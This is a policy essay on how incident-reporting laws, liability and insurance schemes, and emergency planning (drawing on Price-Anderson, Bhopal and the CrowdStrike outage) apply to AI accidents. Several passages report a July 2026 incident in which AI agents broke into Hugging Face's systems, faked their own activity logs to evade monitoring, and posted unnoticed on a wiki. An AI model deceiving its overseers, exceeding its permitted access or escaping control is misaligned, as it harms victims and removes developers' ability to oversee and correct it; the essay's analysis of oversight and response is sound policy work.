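1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
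4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

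Booth wrote that companies must report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The laws are somewhat broader. A single injury is enough for the first and third kinds of incident, and the fourth requires evidence of a greater risk of harm on the scale Booth described, but no actual harm.

The European code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental-rights law. The first report can be incomplete. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm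 Latham & Watkins describes separate but similar deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems. One accident at a hospital could therefore require reports from both the maker of a medical program and the developer of the model inside it.

None of the three systems publishes individual reports as the NTSB does. California's reports are exempt from public records requests. They can go to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) says even those copies may omit anything a company calls a trade secret. From January 2027 the state will produce a yearly summary that does not name companies, and New York will do the same from 2028. A developer trying to learn from a competitor's accident would probably find little of use in either state's summary.

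### The July incident as a test

The first three kinds of incident under California's law are fairly easy to rule out, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Whether the incident was of the fourth kind is arguable. According to Mission Local, METR's independent report found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that this happened during a hacking test, but the test was meant to measure whether the models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. It is harder to judge whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one such risk, and OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, so a prosecutor could make a respectable case. However, TNW's *OpenAI wants California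 to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a report by Politico that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules, and adds that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

Other parts of SB 53 may apply more directly. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and they can be fined for not following it. OpenAI could have violated the law if its plan promised monitoring that it did not carry out, regardless of what the agents did. The law also protects staff responsible for managing such risks if they warn their managers or the state's attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

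New York's law was not in force in July, but it uses the same definitions, so the result would have been the same if it had been. In the version the legislature first passed, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), reportable incidents included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July incident fits both descriptions. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said this version would have required OpenAI to report it, and he is probably right. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

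Whether the EU's AI Act covers the break-in depends on which model was responsible. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned trials outside a laboratory, so an escape probably doesn't qualify. But OpenAI's first statement, which KQED quotes, named GPT-5.6 Sol as well as "an even more capable pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption is harder to apply to its part in the attack.

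The code of practice covers more than the Act because its reporting commitment applies to "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. OpenAI signed the code, so on a plain reading it had promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its models were involved. But the code uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires some kind of serious harm, and a lawyer could argue over whether the theft of four code repositories qualifies. The Commission's power to fine such companies also began only in August 2026, after the break-in.

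The deadlines matter less than the date from which they run. Suppose the incident had been reportable everywhere:

| When the clock starts | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff see agents using the message board | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The break-in began on 11 July. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, New York's deadline would have been 30 June and California's 12 July. If it had started on 20 July, OpenAI's public admission the next day would have come before every deadline. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. New York's rule is stricter because the period can also start when the company learns facts that would give it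 a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Still, a report on 30 June would have helped only if a state official had seen a danger in it that OpenAI's staff had missed.

OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office about its agents on the German wiki, which had written about 18,000 posts there in two months. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed this in September but would not say when the report had arrived. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or a regulator, had found the agents.

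None of the three reporting rules requires a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation. OpenAI waited nearly four weeks to tell the first Australian agencies about the June intrusions. A duty to warn victims would be easy to add and would let them change their passwords while that could still protect them.

### Where to set the threshold

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at the think tank LawAI, told Booth the bar is so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Most of the argument has been about the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. New York's first version had a higher threshold, 100 people, but would still have covered the July incident because it included incidents that involve no harm. Those were later removed. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 also used 100 deaths, according to an analysis for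 the State Assembly. Amendments there similarly limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. Before Three Mile Island, regulators received more reports than anyone could properly analyse. AI agents misbehave in small ways all the time, and a state office that received a report on each would learn very little. Detailed reports could also show criminals how to repeat an attack.

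A threshold based on harm is still wrong for early warning, because near misses cause little or no harm. The European code defines near misses but only calls for companies to mention relevant patterns of them when reporting something worse. A better trigger would be an easily recognised action, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. OpenAI sent notices to more than 100 organisations over the summer, and a small office could manage even that unusual number.

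OpenAI has now asked California to strengthen SB 53, though it opposed SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. By the time OpenAI made its request, it had also announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). The company may have learned from the summer's events, or it may see an advantage in rules that also bind its competitors, but legislators can judge the proposal on its merits in either case.

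### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

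Outside audits would be the most useful addition to these laws. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's tests in the spring might have noticed that nobody was monitoring them.

But each company will hire its own auditor, and the deadline for hiring one is a month before the deadline for minimum standards. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators to be paid by someone other than the companies they examine, to have access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, and to publish what they find. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees in certifying the 737 MAX is a good reason to insist on this. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline doesn't break the law.

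### Who would pay today

California's maximum fine would pay for about two days of OpenAI's search through its old records after the July incident. The European fine is much larger, since 3% of turnover is $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. But fines go to governments. To get compensation, someone injured by an AI accident in the United States usually has to sue under ordinary law, which often means proving that a particular company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

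New EU rules on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier for consumers to claim compensation. The rules explicitly cover software and AI, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. Only individuals can claim under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

Even a victim who wins in court may not get paid. A $500 billion accident with a 1% chance of happening this year has an expected loss of $5 billion. But a company worth $50 billion that would be at fault can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A purely selfish company would therefore spend much less on safety than the danger justifies. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem.

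### How the Price-Anderson Act works

American utilities faced the same problem in the 1950s. They refused to build reactors while one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per plant. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, the sum of the two. The cap was 8% of the damage that a government study had estimated that year for a severe accident.

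The Act directs claims to the operator's insurance, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. The insurance covers anyone who is liable, including the company that built the reactor or supplied a valve, so victims don't have to work out who was at fault before they can find someone with the money to pay.

Since the 1970s, the industry has gradually replaced the government's share with its own money. Each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors, about 95 of them, share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A $5 billion accident would cost the insurers $500 million and the owners about $47 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the owners' payments can provide about $15.5 billion, and a surcharge can raise the total to a little over $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and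 Congress has promised only to consider what else to do if the damage exceeds it.

The second layer is money that reactor owners promise to pay if an accident requires it. An owner pays at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so a full payment would take more than six years. No accident has ever required these payments. After Three Mile Island, insurers soon paid living expenses to families who had left, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

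The Act also has a threshold that can leave victims with less protection. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove carelessness. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, because too little radiation had escaped.

### Should AI have the same system?

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed that developers of the most advanced models should carry limited liability for catastrophic accidents, without victims having to prove carelessness. Victims would claim only against the developer, not against the hospital or bank that used the model. Developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, inspect their customers and press for stricter rules, as they have done in nuclear power. His proposal also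 includes events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but didn't. Hatz's review includes some of Trout's work.

Channelling all liability to one company is harder to justify for AI than for reactors. A nuclear operator controls its plant, but an AI accident may be partly caused by a company that connected an agent to a power grid and ignored the developer's instructions. If that company can never be liable, it has less reason to be careful. A developer also cannot supervise people who have downloaded its model.

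A shared second layer would need far larger contributions from each company, because there are few leading developers. If the six companies that agreed to hire auditors had to raise $15 billion between them, each would owe $2.5 billion. That would give them a strong reason to watch each other's safety, as nuclear companies do. But if they train their models in similar ways, several might have accidents at once, and the pool would have to pay for all of them.

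Critics of Price-Anderson have long objected that the cap is a subsidy, because the public bears any damage above it. Its size depends on how likely a huge accident is. If a $200 billion accident has a one in 100,000 chance per reactor per year, not being liable for the $184 billion above the cap is worth about $1.8 million a year to each reactor's owner, or $18 million if the chance is one in 10,000. Published estimates also vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules of the time. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes recalculated it in 1998 as about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008.

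Defenders of the liability cap reply that unlimited liability does little for victims if the company can't pay. Japan sets no cap, but the operator of Fukushima Daiichi had guaranteed cover of only 120 billion yen for the plant. Compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the company survived only because the government took it over and advanced the money. American victims might do better with a guaranteed $16 billion than with an unlimited claim on a bankrupt utility.

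This is a good argument for compulsory insurance but not for a cap on liability, since a law could require insurance without capping liability. Congress granted the cap because utilities would not build reactors without it. AI companies are already building, so a government that capped their liability now would give them valuable protection and get little in return.

Two other proposals try to avoid the subsidy. In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure developers against the worst outcomes and charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident came close to being much worse. Suppose a careless release has a 1% chance of causing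 a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the company pay for that expected harm through the smaller accidents alone, a court would have to add $10 billion to each award.

That is 1,000 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Both proposals also require someone to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and expert estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Trout's fees would at least be spread over many years and revised as evidence came in, whereas a jury would have to choose one number after one accident.

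### What insurers will cover

Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley wanted to exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business's general liability policy may therefore no longer cover an accident caused by its chatbot.

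Insurers worry most about many claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or so at one company, but not losses at thousands of companies from one faulty model. Insurance depends on most customers having no accident in a given year, but customers using copies of the same model could all have one at once. Insurance may also cover little of such a loss. Parametrix, a firm that specialises in insuring outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost large American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this.

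Other insurers see AI as a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025 to combine insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This combination is close to what Trout hopes for, though the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have argued that insurers in general do much less to reduce risk than their supporters think. Insurers often find it cheaper to raise the price or exclude the danger than to inspect every customer.

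The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of California's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves.

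Governments have filled a gap like this before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects stalled because lenders would not finance them without that cover. In November 2002 Congress required insurers to offer it again and promised that the government would share very large losses. A similar arrangement for AI would not need a cap on what developers owe, but the government would still have to decide how much to charge for its share. It charges insurers nothing in advance for terrorism cover.

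## Bhopal, 1984, and emergency plans for AI

Reporting rules and insurance do little for people during an accident, when they need a warning and someone who can tell them what to do. The people of Bhopal, a city of about a million in central India, had neither when a pesticide plant leaked more than 40 tons of toxic gas on the night of 2 December 1984. The leak killed thousands. The chemical industry kept growing afterwards, but many governments began to require companies and towns to plan for accidents.

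### The night of the leak

The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. It made a pesticide using methyl isocyanate, a liquid that boils at about 39°C and gives off a gas that attacks the eyes and lungs. Demand for the pesticide had fallen. By 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and Union Carbide was trying to sell it.

*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that most of the safety equipment was out of service. A refrigeration unit should have kept the storage tank cool, but staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare, which burns it, had been out of action for three months. The tank also held about 42 tons, although the company's rules allowed about 30.

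That evening water got into the tank and reacted with the chemical. The water probably came from workers cleaning pipes, though the company has always blamed sabotage. Staff found a small leak by 11.45 p.m. and decided to deal with it after their tea break. Soon after the break, pressure in the tank forced open a safety valve.

The plant had one siren for its workers and another for the city. Staff could sound them separately, so that small leaks would not alarm the neighbours. On the night of the leak, they turned the public siren off almost as soon as it started, and did not sound it properly until about 2.15 a.m., when the leak had stopped. When the police telephoned, staff twice told them everything was OK. Most people learned of the gas by breathing it, and those who ran breathed in more.

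Doctors at the main hospital heard first that the gas was ammonia, then that it was phosgene, and finally that it was "MIC", an abbreviation they did not know. Union Carbide recommended a cyanide antidote and then withdrew the advice. Twenty years later, according to Broughton, the company had still not said exactly what was in the cloud.

The gas reached more than half a million people. The official count of immediate deaths is 2,259, while Broughton gives 3,800. Other estimates run as high as 10,000 in the first few days, with another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives a total of up to 30,000. The range is wide partly because many survivors left the city and researchers lost track of them.

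The disaster ruined Union Carbide's reputation, but the chemical industry survived. India's income per person nearly tripled over the next 20 years, and the government relaxed some environmental rules to attract foreign investors. Other companies already made the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate, though at a higher cost. Broughton regrets that the disaster did not make people ask whether they needed such products at all.

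### The duty to plan

Europe had started earlier, after an accident in July 1976 at Seveso, near Milan. A chemical plant there released a cloud containing dioxin, a long-lasting poison, and the authorities took more than two weeks to move the first families out. The first Seveso directive followed in 1982, and governments tightened it after Bhopal. The current version, Seveso III, covers about 12,000 sites.

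All of these sites must tell the authorities which dangerous substances they hold and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Those with the largest quantities must also write a detailed safety report and an emergency plan for the site. Local authorities then write a second plan for the surrounding area, and both plans must be tested at least every three years. Neighbours must be told, without having to ask, how they would be alerted to an accident and what they should do. For methyl isocyanate, these stricter duties begin at 150 kilograms, less than 1% of the amount in the Bhopal tank.

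The deaths at Bhopal led the US Congress to pass the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*. A 1985 leak from Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, which sent more than 100 people to hospital, also contributed. The Environmental Protection Agency's *What is EPCRA?* lists the main duties. A site that holds more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous chemical must help local planners prepare for an accident. It must report any significant leak immediately and give the fire department an inventory of its hazardous chemicals. A company may keep a chemical's identity secret from the public, but in an emergency it must tell the doctor treating a victim.

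The planners sit on committees in more than 3,000 districts. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) Local Emergency Planning Requirements* lists the required members, who include firefighters, hospital officials, company representatives and people from community groups and the media. Their plan must specify who is in charge, how to warn people, how to work out which areas a leak would reach and how to evacuate them, and it must include a schedule of drills. India did not adopt rules on planning for chemical accidents until 1996, according to *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India*.

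### Do the plans work?

A team from George Washington University surveyed 1,151 of the American committees in 1994 and found that about a fifth were inactive or defunct, mostly in rural areas. In Europe, 407 of the most dangerous sites had no emergency plan for the surrounding area at the end of 2014, and the authorities had tested only about three-quarters of the existing plans. According to EU Reporter, testing was still a weakness in 2019 to 2022.

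Major accidents in the EU fell from about 30 a year under the previous directive to fewer than 22 a year in 2019 to 2022. Over four years, that is a fall from about 120 accidents to fewer than 88, which is more than chance would usually produce. But factories also produced less during the pandemic, and the current directive requires prevention as well as planning. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the emergency plans save lives once an accident happens.

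Individual accidents are better evidence on that, and some are discouraging. In August 2008 an explosion killed two workers at the plant in Institute, which by then belonged to Bayer, near a tank holding several tonnes of methyl isocyanate. County emergency officials spent hours trying to find out from the company what had exploded. In April 2013 a fertiliser store in West, Texas, caught fire and blew up, killing 15 people, 12 of whom had come to fight the fire or help. The company had told the state that it stored ammonium nitrate, but the firefighters did not expect it to explode. In both cases the people responding lacked information they needed that night, despite the paperwork the law had produced.

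Publishing the inventories may have done more good than the plans did. American companies must report their releases of more than 600 toxic chemicals every year. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about ten years, although companies estimate the amounts themselves and some of the fall came from changes in their estimation methods.

### Where AI planning has got to

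An emergency plan for chemical accidents starts from a list of the substances at each site. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. A city's emergency manager can look up which plants hold chlorine, but not which hospitals, banks and water companies depend on the same model, or what their agents have permission to do. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and companies prepare for loss of control by controlling where a system works, which tools it has and what permissions it has. A basic inventory could record these three things for each critical service, along with how staff would manage if the model became unavailable. Planners would have to keep some of the inventory secret, because it would also help criminals.

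Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the American government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign government, and the use of AI to make biological weapons. They borrowed methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. The government's first exercises, in 2024, were narrower. In June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought together more than 50 experts to talk through a security incident in an AI system. About 150 people took part in a second exercise, set in the financial industry, in September. The main result was a voluntary guide to the information that companies should share with CISA and each other in such an incident, published in January 2025.

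China's written plans for AI emergencies go further. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the authorities are extending the country's general emergency system to AI. The system's four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. A national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025. The detailed measures for prevention and warning are unfinished, and the paper suggests borrowing them from the safety policies of leading AI companies.

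### Noticing the accident and finding its cause

Developers monitor their own models, and the operators of power grids and banks monitor their own networks. In July 2026 the victim, Hugging Face, stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, finds no agreement on which warning signs matter. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely check, and people can run open models where nobody monitors them.

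Developers could help governments plan by sharing what they already know. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a method for identifying how control over a model might fail, and suggests that companies give the resulting scenarios to governments to use in emergency plans and exercises.

Finding the cause is harder. In the United States, the FBI leads the investigation of a serious cyberattack and CISA helps the victims recover, but neither has a clear duty to establish whether an AI system acted on its own. Even ordinary causes take time to find. On 28 April 2025 almost all of Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds, and many people suspected a cyberattack. The Spanish government took seven weeks to publish a report, which found no sign of one. If the long power cut Hinton describes happens, officials will have to make most of their important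 decisions before they know whether AI caused it.

RAND has studied this problem in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Participants play the president's senior security advisers, who must recommend a response to a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. In one scenario, they face a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign government or an AI system acting alone is behind it. Their preferred response depended heavily on which they blamed, because threatening to retaliate makes sense only against a government. Real officials would probably take longer to suspect AI, since the participants knew the exercise was about AGI.

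A plan can reduce the harm done while the cause is still unknown. The first steps, such as disconnecting affected machines and switching hospitals to paper, are much the same whatever the cause. Governments could also copy the American rule for doctors and require a developer to tell emergency officials within an hour or so whether its models were active in an affected system, even if the details are a trade secret. Someone would also need the power to declare an emergency on incomplete evidence. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

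### Stopping the system

The largest developers have built central controls that can quickly stop the models running on their own computers. These controls help only if someone decides to use them. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test in June 2026 but advised against it. The controls also can't stop a model that someone else has downloaded, or undo what an agent has already done with a stolen password. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

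Governments have less practice at stopping an AI model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the procedure is not designed to work within minutes. In the United States, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI. The bill has support from both parties and some of the industry, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

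Turning off a widely used model could harm the hospitals and banks that depend on it, so whoever gives the order would need a list of the services that could manage without it. A switch that could cut off the model from one service at a time would also be more useful than one that stopped everything, because an official is more likely to use it in time.

Most AI safety research is about preventing AI systems from operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little of it addresses what to do once one does. He divides this work into response (containing and neutralising the system) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage).

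### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, though not an AI accident, shows how much work can remain after someone has stopped the cause. CrowdStrike's security program runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers and frequently receives new information about threats. One update contained 21 fields of data where the program expected 20. The program tried to read data that was not there, and the computer crashed. This happened on 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*).

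CrowdStrike found the mistake quickly. The times below are measured from the release of the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. Most come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and those for hospitals come from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025).

| Time since release | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike withdrew the update |
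| 6 hours | 58% of affected hospital services had recovered |
| 48 hours | 8% of them were still down |
| 3 days | CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair |
| 6 days | More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows customers' machines were online; Delta Air Lines was running normally again |
| 11 days | About 99% of the machines were online |
| 18 days | CrowdStrike published its full explanation |

Getting back to 99% took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. The percentages make the recovery look slightly faster than it was, because they include machines that run the program but never crashed.

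Recovery was slow because technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand and delete a file on each. If that took 15 minutes per machine, fixing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours, or about 1,000 people working for a year. Many companies had also encrypted their disks, and a technician had to type a 48-digit key for each one. Some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

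Tully and colleagues tested over the internet whether hospitals' computer services were responding, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals that day. These affected services including patient records, scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. The researchers did not confirm that each hospital used CrowdStrike, and a Microsoft cloud service had failed the evening before, so a few disruptions may have had other causes. But failures of one kind of patient-record connection rose from about six a day to 128, which would be very hard to explain without the update.

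Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates an average loss of $44 million per Fortune 500 company, ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights over five days and expected to lose about $550 million, including $380 million in revenue, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. That is about $420 for each of the 1.3 million passengers affected. Other American airlines suffered the same crash and recovered within a day or two, while Delta struggled to restore the system that assigns its crews. Preparation therefore made a very large difference.

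If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its customers first, perhaps 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases such updates in stages.

The CrowdStrike failure was in most respects an easy emergency. CrowdStrike knew within about an hour that it was responsible, and the faulty file did not spread by itself or resist removal. In the Hugging Face incident, eight days passed between the break-in and the alert that made OpenAI act. An AI accident as widespread as the CrowdStrike failure could involve a similar delay before anyone began the slow work of recovery.

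### Keeping power, payments and hospitals running

Companies that run critical services already plan for breakdowns. Some power stations can restart without outside electricity, which lets grid operators restore the network in stages after a blackout. The North American power industry also rehearses its response to a large attack on the grid every two years. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must test their emergency plans twice a year.

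Most such plans assume that help is available nearby. A hospital that loses its computers, for example, sends ambulances to the next one. If each of its three nearest neighbours has a 1% chance of being down on an ordinary day, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are down is one in a million. On 19 July 2024, about a third of the hospitals in Tully and colleagues' study had disruptions. If the disruptions were scattered at random, the chance that all three neighbours were disrupted was about one in 27. An emergency plan for AI would have to assume that many places fail together, perhaps for weeks.

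Staff also need to remember how to work without the software. Hospitals are often poorly prepared to switch to paper, and the switch makes medical mistakes more likely. The problem will get worse as AI agents take over work that people used to do. A bank that uses an agent to check payments may find that none of its staff has ever checked one. Regular drills with the AI turned off would reveal this, but they take time and nobody requires them.

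Ordinary people can prepare a little too. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days without card payments.

Tully and colleagues know of no American government body or industry group that can see in near real time which hospitals' systems are working. They built a method for doing this as part of a project on ransomware, and it would work equally well for an outage caused by AI. Turning it into a permanent public service would probably be one of the cheapest improvements available.

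### Telling the public and investigating

In the United States, local and federal officials can send warnings to every phone in an area. But they have no agreed message for an AI accident, and the developer, which may know the most about what is happening, has no duty to help write one. The warnings also may not reach people's phones. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, mobile networks failed as their backup batteries ran down, and people listened to battery-powered radios.

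Issuing warnings quickly also carries a risk. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told people across the state that a missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. An AI accident would produce plenty of rumours, and anyone could use AI to fake an official announcement. A useful first message would tell people what to do about money, water or medical care and when to expect the next announcement. It would not need to name a cause, and if officials guessed wrong, people would be less likely to believe them later.

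CrowdStrike's own investigation was good in many ways. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault clearly enough for other companies to check their own software for it, and CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. But, as with OpenAI, the company at fault decided what the investigation would cover.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, was the closest thing the United States had to an independent investigator of such failures. It could not force anyone to hand over evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies. An investigator of AI accidents would need the power to demand records, and developers would have to be required to keep them,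 since a model's activity logs may be the only evidence of what it did.

### Preparing for the political aftermath

Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for how the public and politicians might revolt after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said it prepares for a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. That is much sooner than the forecasting panels expect, though people inside the companies may know things the panels don't.

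These plans mostly aim to influence legislation. The executives know that strict rules are unlikely to pass now, but they are hurrying to educate members of Congress so that they can shape what it turns to after a disaster. Research on focusing events suggests this strategy is sensible. If the companies are the only ones with drafts ready, the law that follows an AI disaster will probably suit them. Other proposals include pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, but these would be more useful to a frightened legislature as bills that specify who must stop what, and for how long, than as slogans.

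Laws prepared in advance can also be bad. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Congress gave 16 of its provisions an expiry date but made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date alone is weak protection. Separating temporary measures from permanent ones would help more. A bill could let the government suspend one kind of use, such as agents that control power grids, for 90 days, and leave permanent rules until an independent investigation has reported. That would also lower the risk of an overreaction like Germany's after Fukushima.

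### Does this neglect everyday harm?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe would object that planning for imaginary disasters takes time away from helping people AI already harms, such as patients denied care by an insurer's algorithm. The history of pesticides supports them. Broughton cites an estimate that pesticide poisoning kills at least 22,000 people in India every year, which is within the range of estimates for the total death toll at Bhopal. Governments wrote emergency plans for the factories, while farm workers kept using dangerous products with little protection.

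Planning for a disaster need not cost much, though. If each disaster of the kind the forecasting panel had in mind cost $100 billion, its experts' estimate of about 3% a year would mean an expected loss of $3 billion a year. If good planning cut that loss by a tenth, which is a guess, it would be worth up to $300 million a year worldwide.

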